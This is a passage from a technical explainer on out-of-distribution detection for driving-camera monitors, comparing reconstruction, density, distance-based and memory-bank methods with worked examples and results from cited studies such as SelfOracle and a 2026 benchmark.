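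His argument about computing time is stronger. The pixel flow added about 0.3 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, and the version with features added between 3 and 22 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. But the images were small crops of single signs, and a flow's computing time grows with the number of pixels, so either version would take far longer on a whole camera frame.

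The choice of attack limits what the AUROC figures mean for sensors. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 grey levels, which is a lot of noise for a working camera. Density scores have also always detected noise well. The thesis includes no black, foggy, blurred or saturated signs, which are the frames that the paradox would affect. Gasimov nevertheless claims, without an experiment to support it, that the monitor also flags general shifts in the environment.

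His tables contain only AUROC, so they do not show how many clean signs the monitor would reject at a usable threshold. He acknowledges that he did not test stickers, patches or shadows, which change a small area and may leave the overall pixel statistics almost normal. He also notes that the attacker in his experiments knows the classifier but not the monitor. Someone who knew both could search for noise that fools the classifier while keeping the flow's likelihood high.

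## Does a poor reconstruction mean that a frame is unfamiliar?

Reconstruction scores, like density scores, need only normal frames for training. The network learns to copy these frames under a restriction that stops it from passing the pixels straight through. The method assumes that the network will copy unfamiliar frames badly.

### Compress, rebuild and compare

The oldest restriction is a narrow layer. An autoencoder consists of two networks joined in the middle. The encoder f turns a frame x into a code, a short list of numbers, and the decoder g turns the code back into an image x′ = g(f(x)). The narrow point between them is the bottleneck. For an image with W×H pixels and C colour channels, the usual score is the mean squared error

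e(x) = (1/WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

where the sum runs over every pixel and channel. Training adjusts both networks to make e as small as possible on average over normal frames. The monitor then flags any frame whose error exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a camera has two pixels that always have nearly the same value in normal frames, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The encoder can then compress each frame to one number, the average of the two pixels, and the decoder outputs that number twice. A slightly noisy normal frame (0.42, 0.38) comes back as (0.40, 0.40), with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The frame (0.9, 0.1) comes back as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.16, so the monitor flags it even though training included nothing like it.

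The assumption also holds in a demonstration from the tutorial *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022). An autoencoder trained on 60,000 handwritten digits rebuilt 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe. The shoe had the highest error, 0.062.

### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

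Σ ½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, whatever the image shows. A number in the code can carry information about the image only if its μ or s differs from those values, so the penalty limits how much the code can carry, even if the code is long. With suitable scaling, the reconstruction error and the penalty together also bound the likelihood, so a VAE can supply either a reconstruction score or a density score.

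A diffusion model needs no narrow layer. The monitor adds noise to the frame, and the model restores it. *DUO* writes the score as

s(x) = average of ‖D(αx + βε, t) − x‖²

Here ε is random noise, α and β set the proportions of frame and noise in the mixture, t is the noise level, and D is the denoising network. The average covers several noise levels and draws of ε. The model can restore almost any frame when there is little noise, but under heavy noise it must generate most of the picture, so even a familiar scene differs from the result. Other detectors hide part of the frame and use the model to fill it in.

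*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes methods that reconstruct a medical scan as if the patient were healthy, so that differences between the original and the reconstruction indicate disease.

### Plain images are easy to rebuild

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained several autoencoders on the CIFAR-10 photographs and scored images from other collections. The table gives AUROC, with results for their modified autoencoder, described below, in the last column.

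| OOD images | Autoencoder | VAE, reconstruction score | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey images | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.963 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.920 |
| Clothing | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.819 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.655 | 0.662 | 0.887 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.006 means that the ordinary autoencoder rebuilt almost every grey image better than almost every photograph of the kind it was trained on. As with density scores, noise was easy to detect, but house numbers scored as more normal than those photographs.

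Most of an autoencoder's error comes from fine detail that the code has no room for, and a grey image has no such detail. For a linear autoencoder, reducing the contrast around the average image to a fraction c multiplies every pixel's error by exactly c and the squared error by c². If fog leaves 22% of the contrast across the whole frame, the squared error falls to about 5% of its clear-weather value. A monitor that flags only high errors would then give the foggy frame a better score than the clear one. Deep networks are not linear, but the results for grey images are consistent with this effect.

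Detailed scenes reconstruct poorly even when they are familiar. A short code cannot store the position of every leaf on a hedge, so a decoder trained on squared error does best by outputting an even green. This leaves an error equal to the variance of the leaves around that green. If their brightness has a standard deviation of 16 grey levels out of 255, the error is (16/255)², or about 0.004, even if the training data contained thousands of hedges.

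Diffusion models do not escape this. *DUO* proves that, for an ideal denoiser, the difference between the average scores of OOD and normal frames has two parts:

difference = (difficulty of OOD frames − difficulty of normal frames) + mismatch

Difficulty is the error that remains when the denoiser is ideal for that kind of frame. Mismatch is the extra error from using the normal denoiser on OOD frames, and it is never negative. Suppose that normal pixel values have a variance of 1 around their mean, that the OOD frames are faded to half the contrast and so have a variance of 0.25, and that the monitor adds noise with a variance of 1. If the values are Gaussian, the ideal denoiser for normal frames halves each noisy value's distance from the mean. Its average error is 0.5 on normal frames and 0.3125 on faded ones. An ideal denoiser for faded frames would have an error of 0.2, so their difficulty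 is 0.3 lower than that of normal frames, while the mismatch adds only 0.1125. The faded frames therefore look more normal than the normal frames do, much as low entropy raised their density score.

An unfamiliar frame can also be reconstructed well because it lies between two kinds of normal frame. If the denoiser was trained only on bright days and dark nights, heavy noise could make the two hard to distinguish. The denoiser's best estimate would then be something in between, which would be wrong for both but might be nearly right for dusk.

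### How wide should the bottleneck be?

If the code is as long as the frame, the network can learn to copy any input. Yoon and colleagues gave an autoencoder a three-number code for points with two coordinates, and it learned to copy its inputs almost exactly, so its error no longer separated strange points from normal ones. *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022) compared 19 autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. Those with short codes turned foreign images into digits, which gives a large error, while those with long codes could rebuild them as characters that were not digits.

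Shortening the code also removes detail from normal frames, which raises the reconstruction error on hedges and gravel. The network may still reconstruct unfamiliar images well, because it can recombine familiar parts. Yoon and colleagues trained on nine digits and treated the tenth as unfamiliar. The ordinary autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.902 when the missing digit was 8, but 0.537 when it was 9 and 0.131 when it was 1. They point out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks similar to a 9. A network might likewise reconstruct an unfamiliar vehicle well from familiar wheels, windows and painted metal.

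*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct inputs that are far from the training data. A trained linear autoencoder keeps the part of each input that lies on a flat surface through the data and discards the rest. Any point on that surface has an error of zero, however far it is from the nearest training example. In the two-pixel camera, the autoencoder reconstructs a fully saturated frame (1, 1) exactly. The frame's error is lower than that of every noisy normal frame, although no pixel value in the training data exceeded 0.7.

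Networks with ReLU units behave similarly beyond the edge of the data, where they become linear. The same property made classifiers overconfident far from their training images. Smooth sigmoid units, whose output levels off, reduced the problem in small two-dimensional tests. But when the normal data formed two separate clusters, the network could still reconstruct points between them well.

Bouman and Heskes then trained an image autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. By decoding selected codes, they found an artificial image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-rebuilt training digit. The comparison somewhat favors their argument, because two numbers are too few to rebuild real digits well, and a camera might never produce such an image. The more worrying result for a deployed monitor is that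 the fault depended on the chosen digits and the random starting values, and sometimes disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. Tests on normal frames would not reveal it. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such images deliberately before relying on the detector.

### Two repairs and their running time

Ordinary training contains nothing that discourages good copies of strange images. The normalized autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues adds this by turning the error into a probability density:

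p(x) = exp(−e(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant, and Ω makes the total probability 1, so raising the density of normal images requires lowering it elsewhere. During training, a random search finds images that the network currently reconstructs well. Each update lowers the error on the training images and raises it on the images found. Besides the gains in the table, this training method raised the average AUROC on the missing-digit test from 0.677 to 0.955.

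Scoring a frame still takes one reconstruction, so the monitor runs no slower. The search adds computation to training, however, and Yoon and colleagues tested detection on images of at most 32×32 pixels. They also chose the settings using a separate OOD collection, which departs slightly from training on normal frames alone.

*DUO* combines a diffusion model's reconstruction error with a second measurement from inside the model. It changes the noisy frame slightly in 32 random directions and records how strongly the values in one middle layer respond. To choose that layer without OOD images, it uses rotated and flipped copies of normal images instead. It scales each measurement by its usual spread on normal images and adds the two with fixed weights.

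*DUO* achieved an average AUROC of 0.897 across 12 pairs of image collections, compared with 0.817 for DDPM-OOD, a detector that uses only reconstructions from a diffusion model. But with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, *DUO* reached only 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 against celebrity faces. Its tests included no driving images.

| Detector | Passes through the network per image | Seconds per image |
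|---|---|---|
| *DUO* | 197 | 0.28 |
| DDPM-OOD (adds noise and restores the image) | 350 | 3.62 |
| LMD (hides parts and fills them in) | 10,000 | 190.85 |

These times are for single images on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. At 30 frames a second, *DUO* could check about one frame in nine, and a car at 100 km/h would travel almost 8 metres during each check. The benchmark images are also small. A 1280×720 frame has 900 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so a monitor would need to shrink the frame or take much longer. A clinic might tolerate a few seconds per scan, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* still describes the many restoration steps as an obstacle to real-time use there.

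### Scoring by image region

Averaging over the frame creates a separate problem, which better training does not solve. Suppose that a strange object covers 1% of the image and that the network rebuilds it badly, with a squared error of 0.09, equivalent to a difference of about 77 grey levels at every pixel. The rest of the image has an error of 0.001. The frame's score is

0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0019

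A familiar frame full of leaves has an average reconstruction error of 0.004, so the monitor scores it as twice as abnormal as the frame with the object. Any threshold low enough to flag the frame with the object would also flag the leaves.

The monitor already has the error of every pixel, so it can average the errors over each tile instead of the whole frame and use the highest average as the frame's score. The table is for frames divided into 100 equal tiles.

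| Frame | Whole-frame average | Highest tile |
|---|---|---|
| Object inside one tile | 0.0019 | 0.090 |
| Object split equally between four tiles | 0.0019 | 0.023 |
| Leaves spread evenly over the frame | 0.0040 | 0.004 |
| Leaves packed into 5 of the 100 tiles | 0.0040 | 0.061 |

The object now scores more than 20 times as high as evenly spread leaves. If it straddles four tiles, the factor is still about 6, and overlapping tiles would recover most of the loss. But a dense hedge in a few tiles scores higher than an object split this way, so detailed normal scenes are still a problem when we take the maximum.

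The monitor can deal with some of this by comparing each tile's error with the usual errors at that position. With a fixed camera, a tile that always shows a hedge gets a high limit. On a car, roadside tiles would have high limits and road-surface tiles low ones. An object on the road would therefore be easier to detect than the same object against a hedge, which suits a monitor looking for obstacles in the car's path.

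More tiles also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of 100 tiles wrongly exceeds its limit in 1% of normal frames, and the tiles are independent, 63% of normal frames trigger an alarm. Keeping the rate for the whole frame at 1% requires a rate of about 0.01% per tile. Neighbouring tiles usually show related content, so the real effect is smaller, but engineers still need to set the threshold on the frame's final score rather than on single tiles.

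*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews methods that apply the same idea to individual pixels, marking those that belong to unfamiliar road obstacles.

Tiles do not help with fog or a covered lens, which can lower the error everywhere. A lower limit on the error could catch these frames, just as the typicality test rejects densities that are too high. The limit would need to allow for empty roads and cloudless skies, which are also easy to reconstruct.

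### SelfOracle

SelfOracle was an early test of reconstruction scores on a simulated self-driving car. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) used Udacity's driving simulator, where three networks trained to imitate human driving steered the car from camera images at up to 48 km/h. The training data contained 124,638 images from three tracks in normal conditions.

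They defined a misbehaviour as a collision or a departure from the road, both of which the simulator recorded automatically. They did not count wrong steering angles, because several angles can be acceptable on the same bend.

The test consisted of 72 two-lap runs, one for each combination of three networks, three tracks and eight conditions. The conditions were normal weather, a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-and-night cycle combined with rain, snow or fog. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. A warning counted as correct if it came in a window that ended 50 frames before a misbehaviour, so the car would have had more than four seconds to react.

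SelfOracle smoothed the reconstruction errors over time and set the threshold from their distribution in normal driving. The table shows the results for a threshold that 5% of normal errors should exceed.

| Reconstruction network | Misbehaviours predicted | False alarms in altered conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
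| Autoencoder with one hidden layer | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Autoencoder with five layers | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Network predicting each frame from earlier ones | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but its results give 4.6% at that setting. False alarms in 4.6% of three-second windows would give a driver roughly one a minute in good weather. A stricter threshold lowered the rate to 0.2%, but it also lowered the share of misbehaviours predicted to 55.9%. In the runs with altered light or weather, 1,027 of the variational autoencoder's 1,432 alarms were false.

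The convolutional autoencoder ranked windows fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.924 for the variational autoencoder. Its 3.6% was low because the threshold lay above nearly all of its scores.

Stocco and colleagues report that the monitor could predict misbehaviours up to six seconds ahead. They caution that this may be due to the design of the tracks, which had unusual conditions much of the time. An alarm that responds to heavy rain will start long before the car leaves the road.

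SelfOracle scored whole frames, which would have hidden small objects. In one example, its errors on normal frames had a mean of about 0.038 and a standard deviation of about 0.010, while the object in the previous section adds only 0.0009 to a frame's score. The tests changed the weather and light but introduced no unfamiliar objects, so they could not reveal this weakness. The results are also broken down by driving network and not by weather, so it is unclear whether fog lowered the errors.

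*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes SelfOracle as effective but says the main criticism of it is that it lacks information about the driving network. SelfOracle and the driving network share only their training images, so a rainy frame gets the same score whether or not the driving network can handle rain.

### The AST 2026 benchmark

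DeepRoad, the method SelfOracle was compared with, measured each frame's distance from the training frames instead of its reconstruction error. It passed the frame through a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced the resulting features to three numbers, and compared these with the numbers for stored training frames. It predicted only 32.7% of misbehaviours, with 9.7% false alarms.

A later and broader comparison, *A Unified Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, AST 2026), reversed that order. It tested nine detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images. The families use reconstruction, probability density, distance from the training data, and generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network. The benchmark created its OOD images by applying three weather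 changes and four adversarial attacks to driving images. It measured AUROC, the trade-off between missed frames and false alarms, and running time.

The distance-based detectors performed best overall, consistently across datasets and conditions, with the density-based ones close behind. Reconstruction and adversarial-network detectors varied more and were less reliable under attacks and complex changes. This fits how reconstruction scores work, since rain streaks add detail that is hard to reconstruct, while haze removes detail.

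The reversal since SelfOracle is probably due partly to differences in how each team built its distance detector. Stocco and colleagues had to write their own version of DeepRoad because its code was not public. They compared frames with only 3,000 stored images, and the three numbers used to describe each frame may be too few for a street scene. The new ranking also does not cover every kind of unfit frame. The benchmark altered existing driving images, so it did not test a blank frame, a blocked lens or an obstacle missing from the training data. Density scores, which came second, are known to fail on blank frames.

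## How can a monitor check that the training data covered this input?

The distance-based detectors that did best in the AST 2026 benchmark assume that a model performs better on a frame if its training data contained similar ones. A coverage check tests whether it did, but engineers first have to decide what "similar" means. For a single physical quantity, a range is enough. If they tested a brake between −30 and 50 °C, a reading of 60 °C is outside the covered range. Ranges stop being useful for images, which have thousands or millions of values.

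### Why the convex hull fails

The natural extension of a range is the convex hull. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, an input x lies in the hull of the training examples x₁ to x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

Predicting inside the convex hull of the training data is called interpolation, and predicting outside it is called extrapolation. People commonly expect extrapolation to be less accurate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the hull.

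Suppose there are 1,000 training frames and each frame consists of independent measurements. On any one measurement, a new frame from the same distribution falls between the smallest and largest training values with a probability of 999/1001, or 99.8%. With 3,072 measurements, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the probability of staying within the range on all of them is 0.998^3072, or about 0.2%. The convex hull of the training frames fits inside this box of ranges, so a new frame is even less likely to fall inside the hull.

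Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point probably lies in the convex hull of the training points only if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions that is about 10¹³ frames, which one camera would need about 12,000 years to record. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 63% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius.

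Real frames are concentrated near the training manifold, and a modest list of numbers (the car's position, the height of the sun, the density of the fog, the positions of other road users) might account for most of the differences between them. A manifold with few dimensions can still require many examples because it curves. For example, a circle is a one-dimensional curve, but a new point on it always lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier points. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the smallest flat space that contains the manifold, which can have far more dimensions than the manifold itself.

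Balestriero and colleagues also tested the hull on the internal features of an image classifier, where the data might be better organised. With 10 of the 512 features, picked at random, 92% of the CIFAR test images lay in the hull of the training images. This fell to 21% with 20 features and to none with 30. A hull monitor would therefore reject practically every normal frame.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. He used an autoencoder to compress the last hidden layer of typical networks and found that its activity occupies a space of few dimensions, fewer for better models. In that space, most test images do lie in the hull of the training set. But he too concludes that hull membership is not the relevant criterion. The pixel-space hull also contains images that no working camera would produce,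 such as the average of a motorway frame and a car park frame, which looks like a double exposure.

### Distance in a learned embedding

A more useful definition of coverage is closeness to actual training examples, but comparing pixel values directly does not work well. If two 1280×720 greyscale frames show the same empty street with sensor noise of 2 grey levels, their squared differences add up to about 8 × 921,600, or 7.4 million. A pedestrian who covers 20×50 pixels and differs from the road by 60 grey levels adds only 3.6 million, about half as much as the noise.

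Engineers pass each frame through an encoder, a network that converts the image into a list of perhaps 500 to 1,500 numbers called an embedding. The encoder is trained to give similar embeddings to images with similar content. The check monitors the perception model's activations if the encoder is part of that model, and the input if the encoder is separate.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the k-th nearest training example. They first scale every embedding to length 1:

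z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here φ is the encoder and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training embedding. The monitor flags the frame if r_k exceeds a threshold, set for example so that 95% of normal frames stay below it. A larger k makes r_k less sensitive to a single odd training image.

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the mean embedding μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

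M(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

With a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. Street scenes don't belong to neat classes, but *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version without class labels detected out-of-distribution images about as well as the version with them.

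A third option is to fit a density to the embeddings, either with a normalizing flow, as described for pixels, or with a Gaussian mixture, which adds up several bell curves:

log p(f) = log Σⱼ πⱼ N(f | μⱼ, Σⱼ)

Here f is the embedding, and πⱼ is the weight of bell curve j, with mean μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ.

The scores can disagree even on a tiny example. Suppose an encoder returns two numbers, roughly brightness and clutter, and we don't scale them to length 1. The training data are four day frames at (8, 2), (9, 2), (8, 3) and (9, 3) and four night frames at (1, 2), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3). Each training frame's second-nearest neighbour is 1 away, so 1 is a reasonable threshold for r₂.

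| New frame | Embedding | In the hull? | Distance r₂ | M, one mean for all frames | M, separate means for day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | (8.5, 2.5) | yes | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Dusk | (5, 2.5) | yes | 3.04 | 0 | 49 |
| Very cluttered day | (8.5, 4.5) | no | 1.58 | 17 | 16 |

Dusk lies exactly at the average of the data, so the version with one mean scores it as the most normal frame possible, although no training frame is near it. The neighbour distance and the version with two means both flag it. The flag shows only that the training data did not cover dusk, and a network that handles day and night might still handle dusk.

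### Neighbours or bell curves?

Sun and colleagues compared neighbour distance with Mahalanobis distance on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over five collections of OOD images, FPR95 was 29% for neighbour distance and 38% for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance did much better on house numbers (9% against 28%) and much worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%). The Mahalanobis score assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a bell curve, and a statistical test showed that they did not.

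The way the encoder was trained had a larger effect than the choice of score. Contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of images from the same class together and pushes different classes apart, lowered the average share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images accepted to 11% for neighbour distance and 17% for a Mahalanobis-based detector. However, the neighbour method still accepted 39% of OOD images from CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images.

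Storing the training data as embeddings is practical. A million embeddings of 768 numbers, at 4 bytes each, take about 3 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues point to search software that finds approximate neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds.

Video makes the threshold harder to set. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a common method, which is to calculate r_k for every training example and use the n × (1 − α)th smallest value as the threshold. With n = 10,000 frames and α = 0.05, that is the 9,500th. In driving data, however, the nearest neighbours of a training frame are the frames recorded just before and after it. With k = 50, which Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, all the neighbours can come from less than two seconds of one drive. The distances are then tiny, the threshold is too strict, and a new drive through familiar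 streets sets off alarms. A similar problem can affect live frames, because 50 close neighbours from one drive are little more evidence than one. Counting the k nearest drives instead of the k nearest frames would solve both problems.

An embedding of the whole frame can hide a small object, much as averaging reconstruction errors can. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) instead uses a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, to get an embedding for each region of the image. It scores each region by the average distance from its embedding to the k nearest stored embeddings.

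### General pretrained encoders as camera monitors

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose image encoders can monitor a driving camera. These encoders are already trained on large, varied image collections, so the monitor needs only normal driving frames to fit its score, and it doesn't need access to the perception model.

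They used four families of encoders in 19 versions:

- CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions
- DINO, which learned without labels, by matching its own outputs for the same image
- DINOv2, which adds the task of filling in hidden parts of an image
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, of which they used only the image encoder

The reference data were the training images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and the normal test frames were its validation images. Of the three groups of OOD frames, the semantic-shift group showed real hazards on the road (Lost and Found) or objects that a generative model had painted into Cityscapes images (Bravo-Synobj). The covariate-shift group had artificial fog, rain and lens flare, and real fog, night, rain and snow from the ACDC dataset. The combined-shift group came from a collection of unusual road obstacles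 and from the Indian Driving Dataset. According to the preprint by Keser and colleagues, the ACDC tests also included clear-weather ACDC images in both the reference data and the normal test frames. Without them, a monitor could detect the change of dataset instead of the weather.

Each encoder was combined with five scores. Three were a Gaussian mixture, a normalizing flow and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal embeddings. The other two used the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. One averages the similarity to all n training frames:

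c(x) = (1/n) Σ cos(f, fᵢ)

The other score is the similarity to the mean embedding. Keser and colleagues introduced it to save time, since it needs one comparison instead of n. But the average similarity over all frames also needs only one comparison, with the mean of the embeddings after each is scaled to length 1. Both scores therefore measure closeness to a single centre and have the same weakness as the one-mean score in the dusk example.

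The table gives FPR95, the share of OOD frames accepted, for four of the combinations.

| OOD frames | Grounding DINO (Swin-B), flow | Grounding DINO (Swin-B), mixture | CLIP (RN50x64), flow | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14), flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road hazards | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Painted-in objects | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Light artificial fog | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Denser artificial fog | 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
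| Artificial lens flare | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Artificial rain | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Real fog | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Real night | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Real rain | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Real snow | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Grounding DINO with a flow was the best combination overall, but it still accepted more than a third of the frames with light fog or real rain. Keser and colleagues attribute the gap between artificial and real rain to the drops that the artificial rain puts on the lens, since the real rain images show only a wet scene.

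The encoder and the score have to suit each other. On the painted-in objects, Grounding DINO reached an AUROC of 0.99 with a flow but only 0.60 with average similarity. Pretraining also made a large difference. With a flow, the same architecture trained only on ImageNet accepted 53% of the painted-in objects, while Grounding DINO accepted 2%. The advantage was less consistent for fog and rain, where an ordinary ImageNet network beat the equally large CLIP network on both when each used a Gaussian mixture.

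Keser and colleagues ran seven existing OOD detectors inside a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, and they mostly did poorly. The neighbour method of Sun and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.68 on real hazards and 0.42 to 0.57 on the other three collections, which is close to chance. GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients, was an exception, with 0.98 on denser fog and 0.99 on artificial rain, but it had only 0.45 on painted-in objects. Keser and colleagues did not combine neighbour distance with the general encoders, so it is unclear whether the neighbour method failed because of its score or because of the segmentation network's embeddings.

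The best figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The preprint reports the two best versions of each encoder family, selected on the same OOD frames used for the reported results, but a manufacturer must choose an encoder before knowing what its cars will encounter. The preprint also says that setting the threshold takes a few normal and OOD samples, which weakens the claim that the method needs no examples of bad frames.

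Keser and colleagues tested whether the flagged images had more errors by running three segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on the Indian Driving Dataset. They ranked the Indian images by log-likelihood under the best monitor and kept only the most familiar ones. Mean intersection over union, a measure of segmentation accuracy, divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area and averages the results over classes, so higher is better.

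| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

Accuracy rises at every step for all three networks, so the score helps predict their errors even though the monitor has no access to them. The gain is modest, since discarding three quarters of the images adds 4 to 6 points. The preprint reports an FPR95 of 0 on the Indian images, so the monitor rejected all of them at its normal threshold, including those the networks segmented best.

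### Memory banks

A monitor can also keep a small set of representative training frames and compare each new frame with those. Yang et al. (2024) call these frames memories. They select them in two stages:

1. Pick a training frame at random, store it as a memory, and set aside every frame within a distance d of it. Repeat with the remaining frames until none is left.
2. Swap memories for other frames at random, keeping a swap if it reduces the total distance between the training frames and their nearest memories.

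Every memory is a real frame, because the average of several images would not look like any real scene. The distance comes from structural similarity, which compares two images window by window in brightness, contrast and pattern. If a window has contrast s₁ in one image and s₂ in the other, the contrast part is, apart from a small constant,

2 s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)

The contrast term of the similarity score is 1 when two frames have equal contrast, and it falls to 0.42 if fog leaves one frame with 22% of the other's contrast. Fog therefore makes a frame less similar to a clear stored frame, though it can make the frame easier to reconstruct. Yang et al. use a version of the distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which reduces the number of comparisons. If two stored frames are 0.7 apart and the new frame is 0.1 from one of them, it must be at least 0.6 from the other, so the software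 can skip that comparison.

Yang et al. tested the method on an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator. The system was trained on 4,488 images from daytime drives with light or no rain, always with a car ahead. They reduced about 2,000 of these images to 141 memories and used 1,000 images from the remaining drives to calibrate the alarm, which combines the distances of several successive frames (the next section explains how).

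The monitor detected all 74 runs with heavy rain and all 27 runs in each of fog, snow and nightfall. It also detected all 27 runs in which a bicycle replaced the car, which made the braking system misjudge the distance and crash. It raised no false alarms in 26 normal runs, though that is too few runs to rule out a false alarm rate of one in nine. A detector based on a variational autoencoder also detected every abnormal run, but it raised two false alarms and took 56 milliseconds per frame, compared with 19 for the monitor. Choosing the memories took about 10 minutes, while training the autoencoder took 3 hours.

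The second test used a physical one-tenth-scale racing car that steered by lidar through an L-shaped track. Its steering networks were trained in a simulator without reflections. On the real track, some laser pulses bounced off shiny walls and did not return properly, so the lidar scans showed free space where there was a wall. Yang et al. built the memory bank from scans recorded in the simulator, where no crash occurred, and tested it on 236 runs, 55 of which included a crash.

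| Detector | Crashes with an alarm beforehand | Share of alarms without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bank, strict setting | 75% | 18% |
| Memory bank, sensitive setting | 91% | 41% |
| Variational autoencoder | 86% | 77% |

The strict setting gave about 14 scans of warning on average. These results are more informative than the simulated ones because nobody designed the reflections as a test.

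When the monitor raises an alarm, it can display the nearest memory and highlight the pixels that differ most, such as those of the cyclist. An engineer can then see what kind of data is missing, which a single density score does not show.

A frame can fall outside the training data without being dangerous. In a further simulated test, an attacker painted misleading lines on the road. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 64. In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) propose that researchers monitor safety directly instead of detecting distribution shift. Insup Lee also worked on the memory bank.

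### Coverage by described conditions

Engineers can also define coverage in words, by labeling the training drives with the conditions listed in the operational design domain and counting the drives with each label. A domain with 6 kinds of weather, 4 kinds of lighting and 5 types of road has 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 combinations, some of them rare and expensive to record. If engineers require only that every pair of values from different categories occurs together, they need 24 weather–lighting pairs, 30 weather–road pairs and 20 lighting–road pairs, or 74 in total.

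| What the data must contain | Items to cover | Fewest combinations that cover them |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 15 | 6 |
| Every pair of values | 74 | 30 |
| Every full combination | 120 | 120 |

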